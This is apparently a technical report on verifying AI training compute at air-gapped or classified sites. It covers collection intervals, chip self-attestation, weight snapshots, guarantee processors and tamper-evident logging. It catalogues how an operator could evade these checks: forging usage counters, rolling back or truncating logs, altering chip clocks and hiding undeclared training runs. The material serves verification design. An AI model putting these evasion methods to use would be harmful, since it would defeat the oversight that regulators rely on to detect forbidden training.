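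Late detection is also worse for AI than for nuclear material because a model is easy to copy. Inspectors who find diverted plutonium can, in principle, recover it. Shavit notes that once a forbidden training run has produced a model, people can copy its weights undetectably and run them on consumer GPUs. An air gap makes it harder for a thief to copy the weights, but the operator controls what leaves the site and could carry them out on a drive.

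Unused compute, unlike plutonium, cannot be stockpiled, because a chip that sat idle in March has no extra capacity in April. But the operator can store a half-trained model, pass several inspections, and then finish training it. A stored model, like one brought in from elsewhere, would shorten every deadline in the table of collection intervals.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, still finds the nuclear comparison useful because both cases involve dual-use equipment, sensitive secrets and well-resourced opponents. He argues that states must be able to catch violators quickly, partly because weak verification gives even a reluctant state a reason to cheat before others do. But he also expected states to accept a smaller verification burden for AI than for nuclear weapons, since AI security was a lower priority at the time. More frequent visits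 to classified clusters would add to that burden.

### Three ways to write the rule

The simplest rule is a fixed calendar interval, such as a collection every 30 days. Everybody can plan for it, and a missed collection is obvious. But it treats very different clusters alike. If handling takes 15 days, a 30-day rule gives an operator up to 45 days before anyone stops it. In that time, at 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100-class chips would perform 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP and 100,000 would perform 1.6 × 10^26. The rule would burden the small site for little benefit and miss the deadline at the large one by more than a month.

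An interval scaled to cluster size fixes most of this:

longest collection interval = time the cluster needs to reach the threshold − handling time

The verifier would have to recalculate the interval whenever the operator added or replaced chips, so the operator would have to report new chips before switching them on. The rule would also need to count all of an operator's clusters together. Otherwise an operator could split 10,000 chips between ten sites, claim the 274-day interval for each and combine the sites' results. Since the rule depends on capacity, a cluster that mostly sits idle would get as many visits as a busy one of the same size.

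A compute-based rule would require a report after a cluster had done a set amount of computation. For the example cluster, the largest safe amount is about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP if it runs at no more than 40% utilisation, because it could do another 5.2 × 10^24 during the 15 days of handling. The report would be due after 14 days at 40% utilisation and after 28 days at 20%, so an operator that used its cluster less would get fewer visits. At full speed the cluster would do 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP during handling alone, so this rule wouldn't work for a cluster that is too fast for the other two rules.

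The bigger difficulty with a compute-based rule is that nobody outside an air-gapped site can see how much compute the cluster has used. If no report arrives for two months, the cluster may have been idle, or the operator may have tampered with the counter. The rule therefore needs a calendar limit too. It would be sensible to make a report due at the set amount of compute or at the end of the size-based interval, whichever comes first. The compute threshold would mainly trigger reports during unusually heavy use.

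Another option is to have the chips stop when they reach the limit. Harack and colleagues note that licensing, in which hardware needs permission to run certain work, enforces the rules before the computation happens. If the verifier sent in permission for 5 × 10^24 FLOP at a time and gave no more until it had checked the previous records, the example cluster could not pass 10^25 unnoticed, however fast it ran or however long the verifier took to respond. But at 40% utilisation it would work for about 14 days and then sit idle for 8 while the verifier cleared and analysed the records. The operator would also have physical access to the chips enforcing the limit. Shavit warns that a well-resourced operator with unlimited access can defeat a chip's security features, so inspectors would still have to check the chips for tampering.

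### Should isolated sites get longer?

Harack and colleagues say that verifiers generally want short delays, to limit how long an operator can break the rules, while operators generally want longer ones to protect their secrets. Operators of isolated sites have a strong case for longer delays, because every collection brings an outsider or a storage device close to classified work, and staff have to search the records for anything sensitive. If they rush, they may release a secret or hold back records the verifier needs. Older records may also reveal less about current operations.

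But isolation is also a reason to collect evidence more often. A connected site can send evidence every minute, while the verifier learns almost nothing from an air-gapped one between visits. Harack and colleagues doubt that anyone yet knows how to verify an air-gapped facility reliably. They also suggest that both sides might prefer shorter delays, because frequent checks can make cooperation more stable.

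Harack and colleagues separate when an operator commits to a record from when the verifier checks it. For example, an operator could hand over a cryptographic fingerprint of its records every week and let the verifier see the contents three months later. That would make it much harder to rewrite the records in the meantime. It would not help the verifier stop a run, because the verifier can't act on contents it hasn't seen. The arrangement therefore suits a notification law much better than a ban.

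A site with a good history could also earn longer intervals. Under its older definitions, which Cochran quotes, the IAEA could relax its timeliness goals in states where it had found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity. But an operator could behave well for two years to earn a long interval and then use it for a single forbidden run, so even the relaxed interval should satisfy the inequality, at least at realistic utilisation.

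If a site needs long reporting delays for security reasons, it can limit the size of its cluster to make them acceptable. Quarterly collections plus 15 days of handling add up to 105 days. A site could stay below 10^25 FLOP over that period with about 2,800 H100-class chips at 40% utilisation, or 1,100 at full speed. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, it could have ten times as many.

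## Recording chip activity while disconnected

Whatever collection interval the verifier chooses, the chips at an isolated site have to produce their records without a request. Ordinary attestation only responds to requests, so a chip that receives none for three months has no record of that time. Researchers working on small unattended devices had the same problem and published a solution in 2017.

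### Devices that measure themselves

Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik (2017), in *ERASMUS*, describe a protocol in which a device attests on its own schedule and saves the results. They were worried about malware that infects a device, does its work and leaves before the next attestation request. The device then passes the check because it is clean at that moment. Under ERASMUS the device builds up a history, and the verifier collects it later:

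1. At a scheduled time, protected code on the device computes a hash of the device's memory.
2. The code computes a message authentication code (MAC) over the time and the hash. A MAC is a short tag that only someone with the secret key can produce.
3. The device stores the time, the hash and the tag in ordinary memory.
4. When the verifier asks, the device hands over the backlog, and the verifier checks each tag and compares each hash with the expected value.

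record = time, hash of memory, MAC(time, hash of memory)

Ordinary memory is good enough because only the protected code can read the key. Malware can delete or alter a record, but it can't forge a valid one, so the damage gives it away at the next collection. (Being sure that no record is missing, and that the times are true, takes further measures.)

The device has a fixed number of storage slots and overwrites the oldest record when they are full. This gives a rule for how long the verifier can wait:

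collection interval ≤ number of slots × measurement interval

A device with 12 slots that measures itself every hour needs a collection at least every 12 hours.

If the schedule is regular, malware can arrive just after one measurement and leave just before the next. Carpent and colleagues therefore suggest irregular gaps. The device chooses each gap, within a set minimum and maximum, using a random number generator seeded with its secret key, and it hides the timer from other software. A verifier with the same key could work out when every record was due. The buffer has to be large enough for the shortest gap. If gaps vary between 5 and 15 minutes, guaranteeing 90 days of history takes 25,920 slots, twice as many as a fixed 10-minute gap would need.

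On a 1 GHz development board with 10 MB of memory to check, handing over stored records took 0.015 milliseconds, compared with 285.6 milliseconds for a fresh measurement, because the device had already done the slow work of hashing. This speed hardly matters for an AI cluster, where the records are useful because they cover the weeks when nobody was there.

Carpent and colleagues describe a version that combines stored records with live requests, and they don't intend the records to replace those requests. An inspector at an air-gapped site could also use both, by bringing in a nonce to check the chips' current state and collecting the stored records of their earlier activity.

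### What changes for AI chips

ERASMUS protects an honest owner's device from malware. In compute reporting, the owner is the suspect and has the chips in its own building. The protocol depends on a key and a clock that are protected from software, but an operator can attack them with laboratory equipment.

The chip also needs a different kind of key. In ERASMUS, the device and the verifier share one key, and anyone who has it can produce a valid record. An operator accused of a secret training run could reply that the verifier had made up the evidence. A public-key signature avoids this, because the chip signs with a private key that the verifier never has. ERASMUS allows for signatures, and the only drawback it mentions is that each measurement would take more computation, which an AI chip making a few records an hour can easily handle.

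A hash of the whole memory is also much less informative on an AI chip than on a sensor. A sensor's program should be the same every time, so the verifier can compare its hash with a known good value. A chip training a model changes its memory at every step, so the hash won't match any known value. The hash is useful only if somebody keeps a copy of the memory contents that the chip hashed.

Hashing time grows in proportion to memory, so hashing an H100's 80 GB of memory at the development board's speed would take about 38 minutes (an original calculation). Shavit expects hashing to add little overhead if the firmware can use the AI chip's own processing power.

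The device may also be too busy to stop for a measurement. Carpent and colleagues let a device postpone one that would interrupt urgent work, but warn that malware could abort every measurement by claiming that its work is urgent. An operator training a model across thousands of synchronized chips could always make that claim.

### Software hashes

The simplest data for an AI chip to record are the firmware hashes it already produces for attestation. If the chip signs them every 10 minutes, the verifier learns that the approved firmware was running throughout the offline period, not just on the day of the inspection.

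The record could also cover the job's software. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes work on this by the companies EQTY Lab and Mithril Security. In EQTY's approach, keys in the server's processor and the GPU sign a record of the software loaded at the start, and a temporary key signs any code or data loaded later. An auditor with the full logs could then check that the declared program ran. But the operator could run a different program without the logging, and the auditor would see only a period with no log.

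### Counting operations

AI chips already have counters that show how heavily they are being used. Pedersen and colleagues estimate utilisation from the clock speed and the share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores (the units that multiply matrices) were active.

utilisation ≈ share of cycles with tensor cores active × (clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

If an H100's tensor cores were active for 50% of the cycles in a 10-minute period and the clock ran at 80% of its maximum, utilisation was about 40% and the chip did about 2.4 × 10^17 operations in 16-bit arithmetic.

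In controlled tests, this method came within two percentage points of the true figure after a correction for padding. Chips multiply matrices in fixed-size tiles and fill any part-empty tile with zeros, and the counter includes that wasted work. Across the 608 H100 training jobs, the correlation with the training software's figures was 0.78, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement came from errors in the software's figures.

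The activity counter averages over the whole interval. A job that ran from 14:05 to 14:50 would therefore raise the average in the 15:00 record, even though a single reading at 15:00 would not show it. Clock speed is a momentary reading, so the recorder should take it many times during the interval and average the results.

The activity counter ignores the number format, so unless the record includes the format, the verifier has to assume the fastest one.

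The counter also misses work on the chip's general-purpose cores, but this matters less because, on an H100, those cores do one-sixteenth as many operations per cycle as the tensor cores. If the operator of the example cluster of 10,000 H100-class chips hid all its work there, the cluster could do at most about 4.9 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, about half the EU threshold.

The bigger problem is that the operator can falsify the counters. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026), the H100 has no built-in sealed log, and anyone with privileged control of the server can reset, forge or suppress the counters. At an air-gapped site, the operator's own administrators have that control. Signing the readings afterwards would only prove that nobody had changed them since, even if they were already false.

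*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting the meters inside a secure area of the chip. The chip would generate its own key pair, share the public key before any measurements begin, and then sign each reading with the private key. The paper lists tampering with the meters or the secure area among the possible attacks, so the scheme still depends on how well the hardware resists tampering by its owner.

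### Weight snapshots

Even a perfect count shows only how much arithmetic a chip did and not which model it was for. Shavit's weight snapshots are meant to fill this gap. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large model has too many to fit on one chip, so each chip holds a slice. Shavit proposes the following steps:

1. At a random moment, the firmware interrupts the chip and freezes it briefly.
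2. The chip sends a copy of its slice of the weights to the server, which saves it in storage that the operator controls.
3. The firmware computes a hash of the same slice.
4. The firmware writes the hash to permanent memory on the chip, where only the firmware can write.
5. Later, the verifier reads the hash and asks the operator for the matching copy.

Only the original data will produce that hash, so the operator can't hand over a different copy. In a separate check, the verifier can then test whether the declared training would have produced those weights. Snapshots have to be taken at random times because an operator who knew the schedule could swap in fake weights just before each one.

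Shavit also describes a version in which the chip signs the hash, sends it to a central server and waits for an acknowledgement before resuming work. At an air-gapped site, that chip would stop at its first snapshot and never restart. Shavit notes that storing the hash on the chip instead is useful for such sites. On-chip storage also suits a classified site because the weights stay on site and the chip's log holds only short hashes.

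The firmware has to identify which part of the memory holds the weights, and this varies between programs. Shavit suggests logging the region that supposedly holds the weights together with the compiled code, so that somebody can later check whether the region was correct.

Non-AI work is harder to handle. A climate simulation, for example, has no weights to record, and Shavit knows of no straightforward way for the chip to distinguish it from training. Until there is one, some chips would have to be exempt. That would leave a serious gap in reporting at a weapons laboratory, where physics simulations could take up much of the machine.

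The chipmaker would also have to sign only firmware that takes snapshots, and the chips would have to refuse older versions. Shavit points out that NVIDIA used a similar firmware mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its GPUs.

### What the snapshot rate buys

Shavit's worked figures assume 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, or one every 10 days on average. Because the snapshots come at random, the chance that a chip has taken at least one is:

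chance = 1 − e^(−snapshots per day × days)

| Days of activity | Chance of at least one snapshot on a given chip |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% |
| 7 | 50% |
| 14 | 75% |
| 30 | 95% |
| 90 | 99.99% |

After 30 days, an inspector who examines one chip will almost certainly find a snapshot from that period. After seven days, half the chips will have none, so the inspector would need to examine nearly twice as many to find the same number with a snapshot.

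If the verifier collects the hashes from every chip, each chip can take snapshots much less often. The chance of at least one snapshot then depends on the total chip-days a job uses. Thirty chip-days gives the same 95% chance whether one chip works for a month or 10,000 chips work for about four minutes. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes 289,000 H100 chip-days and would leave about 29,000 snapshots.

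Snapshots also slow the cluster down, since the other chips in a training run may have to wait while one is frozen. In the worst case, the chip copies its full 80 GB of memory before it resumes. An H100's standard connection to its server carries about 64 GB a second in each direction, so the copy takes about 1.25 seconds. The example cluster takes 1,000 snapshots a day, and if all 10,000 chips stop for every one, it loses about 21 minutes a day, or 1.4% of its time. With 100,000 chips in one run and the same number of snapshots per chip, the loss would be about 3.5 hours a day.

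These are this report's own calculations, and a design that copied only the weights or finished copying in the background would do better. Still, lowering the rate per chip as clusters grow makes sense. At 0.01 snapshots per chip per day, a cluster of 100,000 chips would again take 1,000 snapshots a day, and a run of 10^25 FLOP would still produce about 2,900.

### How much storage the records need

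A basic record needs the chip's identity, the time, the software hashes, the counter readings, the hash of any new snapshot and a signature. That comes to a few hundred bytes, so allowing 1 KB per record leaves some room. One record every 10 minutes makes 144 a day, or 12,960 per chip over 90 days.

A more detailed log could list every kernel, a small program that the server sends to the chip. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate 10 kernels a second at 1 KB each. The totals below are original calculations for the example cluster over 90 days.

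| What the chips store | Per chip | All 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot hashes (32 bytes each) at 0.1 a day | about 290 bytes | 2.9 MB |
| One 1 KB record every 10 minutes | 13 MB | 130 GB |
| Kernel log at 10 KB a second | 78 GB | 780 TB |
| Full 80 GB memory copies at 0.1 a day | 720 GB | 7.2 PB |

The basic records for the whole cluster would fit on one portable drive. Petrie and Aarne recommend signatures that resist quantum computers for this kind of hardware. Under the main US standard, these signatures are at least 2.4 KB each, which would bring the total to about 440 GB.

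The 7.2 PB of copies can be stored on the servers that made them. An eight-chip server would need 5.8 TB, and NVIDIA's eight-H100 server comes with about 30 TB of data drives. The 7.2 PB total is an upper limit, since training fills much of a chip's memory with data other than weights. The copies don't have to leave the site unless the verifier and operator agree to it.

The operator has to keep the copies until the verifier has finished with them. With the 15 days of handling assumed earlier, that means 105 days of storage, or about 8.4 PB.

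The buffer for the small records also needs spare capacity. If it holds exactly 90 days and the inspector arrives 10 days late, the chips will have overwritten the first 10 days. An operator could then erase records by delaying a visit. Doubling the buffer would take only another 13 MB per chip, and the rule could also treat a late visit as a gap that the operator has to explain.

### A separate processor for the records

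Snapshots and counters that run on the chip's own firmware require the verifier to trust the chipmaker's closed code. Shavit notes that a chipmaker could collude with the operator to add a backdoor that turns logging off, which is a concern when the verifier is a rival government. As an alternative, Petrie and Aarne propose a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), a small separate "guarantee processor" that monitors the AI chip from inside a tamper-protected enclosure. Its design would be public so both sides could check it.

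In the strongest version of Petrie and Aarne's proposal, all data going into or out of the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor. This processor could replace the network card that connects the chip to the rest of the cluster, which is easier than redesigning the chip. It would have its own clock and enough memory for months of logs, both of which an offline site needs. Ideally, it could also read the AI chip's memory and recompute a random sample of its work. They would like it to match one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell chip, though they say less could work.

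The logs could stay on site, like an aircraft's black box, for investigators to open after an incident. That would appeal to operators of classified clusters, but it is a poor way to find a secret training run, because nobody would know there had been an incident. Petrie and Aarne also suggest giving regulators the logs after a set delay.

The processors could also count computation across the whole cluster. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the companion report, proposes that each processor attach a "receipt" to the results it passes on, recording how much computation went into them. It is difficult to avoid counting the same work twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. A single running total would add B's 3,000 to A's 2,000 and get 5,000, but only 3,000 operations took place. Petrie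 and Aarne would instead have each processor keep a separate entry for every chip and update it only when a higher count arrives. They estimate that a log covering a million chips would take about 30 MB.

Receipts would help with models that arrive partly trained. If a model has already used 9 × 10^25 FLOP elsewhere, its receipt would carry that total into the offline cluster. Without a receipt, the processors would treat the model as unexplained outside data, and the cluster could use it only after an auditor vouched for it or a waiting period passed. In Petrie and Aarne's example, each run stops at 10^26 FLOP and outside data waits three months, so reaching 10^27 FLOP would take at least 30 months. They suggest proving the wait with an auditor's statement or a public blockchain. At an air-gapped site, a person would have to carry that proof in.

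FlexHEG remains a design, though Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that takes high-resolution power measurements, which is far short of the full system. They estimate that a $10–100 million project could lead to deployment in two to four years if FlexHEG fits easily into existing machines. They think nation-state attackers can probably break into the best current enclosures, but they can't say what it would cost per chip. That cost matters because a secret training run would need thousands of compromised chips.

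### Recording from outside the chip

Some proposals avoid trusting the AI chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting taps on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world and hashing everything that passes. An auditor could later pick some of the hashes and demand the data behind them. At an air-gapped site, the taps would have to go between the cluster and the rest of the building. The taps are meant to stop an operator from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work, but they wouldn't catch a drive removed from a server by hand. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months.

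*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the electric current that a GPU draws as evidence of what it is running, with measurements from an NVIDIA H200. The verifier could own the current sensor, so the readings would not depend on a counter that the operator's administrators could reset.

Monfared and colleagues send the GPU a calculation and time the answer, which tends to arrive late if the GPU is busy with other work. Their method doesn't depend on trusted firmware or counters, but someone has to send the calculations and time the answers, so an air-gapped site would have to host a device that belongs to the verifier. They describe the results as rough indicators, not proof.

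### Which methods exist today

| Method | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Firmware hashes in reply to a request | In commercial use |
| Self-measurement on a schedule | Tested on small embedded hardware |
| Operation counts from existing counters | In use across large NVIDIA clusters, without protection from the operator |
| Signed counts from tamper-resistant meters | Needs research and development |
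| Weight snapshots | Design |
| Separate guarantee processor | Design, with a prototype that measures power |
| Network taps | Design from existing components |

Ansari rates on-chip metering as "requires R&D" and compares three ways to build it. Adapting the existing counters would be cheapest but weakest, because they were designed for debugging. A guarantee processor is easier to protect physically but creates a single point of failure. The third would spread about 10,000 tiny security blocks across the chip, so an attacker would have to deal with many of them. The blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100 but would be exposed across its surface.

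Ansari suggests using the existing counters with cooperative domestic operators and developing guarantee processors for cases that need more assurance. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip mechanisms, which would then take another four years to become widespread enough. An isolated site that wanted to start reporting in 2027 would therefore have to rely mostly on firmware checks during visits and on counter logs that its own staff could have altered.

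## Proving that no record is missing, changed or backdated

An operator that has broken a rule has good reason to edit the stored records before an inspector collects them. Signatures stop the operator from changing a record unnoticed, but it can still delete records without detection, because the signatures on the remaining ones stay valid.

The undeclared job in the earlier timetable started at 10:20 on 2 March, on chips that write a record every hour. The inspector had visited at noon on 1 March, so record 1 dates from 13:00 that day. The table shows four records from one of these chips. The readings are invented, and the hashes are shortened to four characters.

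| Record | Time | Tensor cores active | Hash of previous record | Hash of this record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 2 March, 10:00 | 0% | 5d10 | a3f7 |
| 23 | 2 March, 11:00 | 59% | a3f7 | 0c9e |
| 24 | 2 March, 12:00 | 88% | 0c9e | 72b4 |
| 25 | 2 March, 13:00 | 87% | 72b4 | e61d |

The operator wants to hide everything from record 23 onwards and could simply delete those records. Carpent and colleagues describe a subtler method that malware could use. The malware lets the device make its measurement, discards the result, sets the clock back and leaves the device, which then makes a clean measurement for the same hour. Both measurements carry genuine tags. Their defence is a clock that software can't change, but this isn't enough against an owner with laboratory equipment.

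### Chaining and numbering the records

The last two columns of the table form a hash chain, in which each record includes the hash of the one before:

hash of record n = hash(contents of record n, hash of record n − 1)

If the operator changes the 59% in record 23 to 0%, the hash of record 23 is no longer 0c9e, the value stored in record 24. To repair the chain, the operator would have to rewrite every record from 24 on and get a new signature from the chip for each one. Removing a record from the middle breaks the chain in the same way.

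Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998) uses a chain like this for devices such as electronic wallets, whose owners might want to cheat the bank. Each hash depends on all the earlier ones, so a verifier who authenticates the latest hash has authenticated the whole log up to that point.

The chip should also number its records with a counter that can only go up. If the operator sets the clock back after the job, the chip will write a second record for 11:00 on 2 March, but its number will be higher than the original's, which was 23. The verifier will then find either two records for the same hour or, if the operator deleted the original, a gap in the numbering.

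The counter and the latest hash must survive a power cut and be stored where the operator can't overwrite them. Otherwise the operator could copy the chip's memory at record 22, run the job, then restore the copy and let the chip continue from record 22. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, call this rolling back the log and creating a fork. Each branch is consistent on its own, so a verifier can detect the fork only by comparing the log with something it obtained earlier.

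### Changing the key as the log grows

Suppose the operator finishes the job, decides on 20 March to hide it, and steals a chip's signing key. If the chip has used the same key all month, the operator can rewrite the chain from 2 March onward and sign every record again.

Schneier and Kelsey prevent this by changing the key after every entry:

next key = hash(current key)

The machine then erases the current key. Hashing works in only one direction, so a thief who steals the key at noon on 20 March can sign record 457 and everything after it, but can't work back to the key for record 23. Bellare and Yee (2001) call this property forward security and apply it to access logs on computers that intruders may break into. *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, by Ma and Tsudik, describes Bellare and Yee's scheme as changing the key once per period and ending each period with a special entry that gives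 the number of entries in that period.

Schneier and Kelsey also have the machine commit its first key to a trusted computer before logging starts. Nobody can then delete the whole log and claim that it never existed, because the trusted computer has a record of that commitment. In compute reporting, the inspector could record each chip's starting public key during a visit. This would also help if somebody later stole the chip's permanent key. The thief could use it to vouch for a new starting key and a new chain, but the new starting key wouldn't match the one the inspector recorded.

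The original scheme uses a shared key, as ERASMUS does, but Ma and Tsudik also have a public-key version whose entries anyone can verify. On a 2008 laptop, their fastest variant took about 5.6 milliseconds to sign an entry and update the key, and 21 seconds to verify 10,000 entries. At that rate, one such laptop would take about 77 hours to check the 129.6 million records that the example cluster produces in 90 days at ten-minute intervals. Several machines could easily split the work, though modern key sizes would make each check slower.

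Changing keys doesn't help against an operator who takes over the chip before the job starts, because the chip will then log whatever the operator likes. Kelsey wrote in an email, reproduced in Travis H.'s *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006), that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written." Schneier and Kelsey add that an intruder could log a fake break-in hours after the real one, so a tamper alarm dated 20 March doesn't show that the chip was sound on 19 March.

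Still, the operator has to prepare much earlier, compromising the chips before the forbidden run. If the run uses 10,000 chips, it must compromise nearly all of them. This protection depends on the chips erasing old keys properly. An owner who could copy a chip's protected memory every hour would have all of its keys.

### Cutting off the end

A chain protects the middle of a log much better than the end. On 31 March, the operator could hand over records 1 to 22 and say that the chip failed at 10:30 on 2 March. Those records would form an unbroken chain, with no later record to show that any were missing.

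Ma and Tsudik call deleting entries from the end of a log a truncation attack. They found that both Schneier and Kelsey's scheme and Bellare and Yee's were vulnerable to it. A verifier can detect the deletion if it knows how many entries to expect, which requires the machine to log at a fixed rate. Ma and Tsudik disliked this option because most logs record events that happen at irregular times, but it suits compute reporting because the chips already write on a schedule. If the verifier expects 720 hourly records between two visits and gets 22, it can see the gap, but the operator can still offer an explanation.

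Ma and Tsudik's own solution is a single running tag for the whole log:

1. The machine computes a tag for the new entry with the current key.
2. It hashes the new tag together with the running tag to get the next running tag.
3. It erases the entry's own tag, the old running tag and the old key.

To cut the log back to record 22, an intruder needs the running tag from that point, which the machine erased on 2 March. This stops someone who breaks in after that date. But the owner of an AI cluster has access all month, and could save a copy of the running tag every hour if the chip kept it in ordinary memory. The tag would have to stay inside the chip until an inspector asked for it.

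The inspector can check a working chip more simply by sending it a fresh random number, which the chip signs together with the sequence number and hash of its latest record. If that sequence number is 720, the operator has to produce 720 records. The operator can then drop the latest records unnoticed only for chips that can't answer.

Schneier and Kelsey's "hash lattice" can narrow down when a dead chip stopped. In an AI cluster, it could work like this:

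1. Every hour, chip A notes in its log that it is contacting chip B and sends B its latest hash and the time.
2. Chip B checks that the time is about right, logs A's hash and sends back its own latest hash.
3. Chip A logs B's hash. If no answer arrives, it logs an error.

Suppose the operator says chip A died at 10:30 on 2 March, but chip B logged the hash 72b4 from A just after noon that day. The operator's explanation is then false. To hide this, the operator would have to change B's log too, along with the logs of any chips that had since recorded B's hashes. The method works only if the recording software on some chips is uncompromised, because an operator who controlled it on all of them could invent the entire lattice.

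### Leaving a hash with somebody else

Crosby and Wallach assume that the logger may be dishonest from the beginning. Because it writes and signs the whole log itself, it can produce any number of consistent histories. The remedy is to make it hand over a signed commitment, a hash that fixes the whole log so far. Once somebody outside holds the commitment, the logger has to stick to that history. Crosby and Wallach warn that a logger can tamper freely with any entry or commitment that it knows nobody will audit. Between visits, the operator of an air-gapped site has almost that freedom.

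Arranging a log's hashes in a tree greatly reduces the data needed for an audit. With a plain hash chain, showing that one event belongs to a log of 80 million might take 800 MB of data, whereas a prototype using a tree did it in 3 KB. The logger hashes each record, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until a single top hash remains. To show that a record is in the tree, the logger supplies only the neighbouring hash at each level, and the verifier recomputes the top hash.

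The example cluster's 129.6 million records would need a tree of 27 levels, so the neighbouring hashes for one record would take less than 1 KB. A similarly short proof shows that today's log only adds to last month's. An inspector could therefore take away just the 32-byte top hash for the whole cluster, leave the 130 GB of records on site, and ask for any record at a later visit. If there are several verifiers, they should compare hashes, because a dishonest operator could show each a different log.

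This is of little use unless the hash leaves the site often. If the site has no outward link, someone could read the hash out over the phone. Schneier and Kelsey describe a version of their protocol for a voice line, with the hash shortened to 20 digits, but note that this doesn't protect against a cheat who prepares two messages with the same shortened hash. Finding such a pair would take around 10 billion attempts, which is very little work for an AI cluster, so the caller should read out the full hash, about 78 digits for a standard 256-bit hash.

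With the weekly fingerprints that Harack and colleagues suggest, the operator would have only a few days, rather than until 31 March, to produce a convincing false log for the 2 March job. Frequent fingerprints won't stop an operator who has the signing keys and writes false records as jobs run.

### Telling the time without a network

If a record contains a value that nobody could have predicted, the chip made the record after that value existed. If someone outside holds the record's hash, the chip made the record before they received the hash. A verifier needs both to place the record between two moments.

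The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, published *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, as an informational document rather than a standard. The paper describes attestation in general terms and covers three ways to tell whether evidence is fresh.

| Method | How it works | Difficulty at an air-gapped site |
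|---|---|---|
| Synchronised clocks | The device puts the time in its signed statement | Nobody outside can check the clock between visits |
| Nonce | The verifier sends a random number, and the device signs it | The number arrives only when a person brings it |
| Epoch markers | A separate service sends out a new value at intervals, and devices include the latest one | The markers need a way in |

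The IETF's *Epoch Markers*, a 2026 working draft, compares the markers to "time ticks" from a dedicated system called the Epoch Bell. Devices that receive them don't need a trustworthy clock. A site that allowed a one-way inward link could receive markers without letting any data out. The markers would show that a record wasn't older than the last marker in it, but not that the chip made the record before the next marker arrived, so an operator could collect a month of markers and write all the records at the end of the month.

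A nonce at an inspection covers even less. If the inspector brings a random number on 31 March and the chip signs it, the verifier knows that the chip held a certain log on 31 March. The stored records don't contain the number, so it can't show when the chip wrote them. To cover the period between visits, the inspector has to leave a value behind:

1. At noon on 1 March, the inspector gives the chip a random value, and the chip puts it in the opening record of a new chain.
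2. The chip adds records 1 to 720, each containing the hash of the one before.
3. At noon on 31 March, the inspector brings a second random value. The chip signs it together with the number and hash of record 720.
4. The verifier checks that an unbroken chain runs from the first value to the signed hash.

Every record in that chain was made between the two visits, provided the chip's signing key is safe. The order is also certain, but the exact times still come from the chip's clock. An operator who could stop the clock might run a secret job for 29 days, then speed up the clock on the last day to produce a month of idle records, and both ends of the chain would still pass inspection.

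Drift in clocks that nobody has tampered with shouldn't cause much trouble. A quartz clock that is off by 20 parts per million drifts about 2.6 minutes in 90 days, so the verifier could allow several minutes of drift and treat anything larger as a fault that needs explaining.

The window could be much shorter than a month if the verifier left a sealed device on site. Schneier and Kelsey note that the trusted machine in their scheme could be a tamper-resistant token instead of a distant server. Every hour, such a device could give the cluster a new random value and store the cluster's latest top hash. Each record would then be tied to a known hour without an outside link. This combination of published ideas is original to this report. It would depend on nobody tampering with the device during its month in the operator's building, so inspectors would have to examine its seals at every visit.

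### Restarts and dead chips

A gap in the log may mean that the chip was off, or that it was running without its recording software. Counters for power and restarts can help to separate the two. Most servers have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip on the motherboard. It can sign a statement called a quote, which includes the verifier's nonce and these readings:

- a clock that counts the milliseconds for which the TPM has had power;
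- the number of times it has been through a full reset;
- the number of times the machine has resumed from sleep or hibernation since the last reset.

Suppose the inspector takes a quote from one server at each visit, 720 hours apart:

| Reading | 1 March | 31 March | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 8,000 hours | 8,655 hours | 655 hours |
| Full resets | 14 | 15 | 1 |

The server was without power for at least 65 hours, and the single reset suggests one outage. The outage could have been longer, because a TPM's owner can move the clock forward, though not back. The reset count is better evidence. If it hasn't changed, the server hasn't rebooted, unless the owner cleared the TPM. Clearing sets all the counts back to zero and should count as a gap. After a sudden power failure, the clock can resume from a slightly earlier saved value, and a flag in the quote indicates when this may have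 happened.

The TPM describes the server but not its GPUs. During those 65 hours, the operator could have moved them to another machine. If this happened across the whole example cluster, the GPUs could have done 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP at full speed, nearly a quarter of the EU threshold.

A restart is ambiguous for the same reason. Maintenance, a power failure and a reboot into software that doesn't keep records would all leave a gap and one extra reset. In Schneier and Kelsey's logging scheme, the machine writes a closing entry and then erases its keys. If the chips did this before every planned shutdown, the verifier could tell an orderly stop from a sudden one, but it still wouldn't know whether the chips stayed off.

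To check for missing records, the verifier needs evidence from outside the server. Baker and colleagues propose analog sensors, such as power meters, as one of six largely independent layers of verification. The sensors would help check that the declared work accounts for all the computation a data centre could have done. The same meters could test a claimed outage, since a server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts when busy. If an operator claimed a 65-hour outage, readings near zero throughout would support that account, provided the GPUs were still in the server. A recorder with its own battery could also help by writing an hourly record that the chip had no power.

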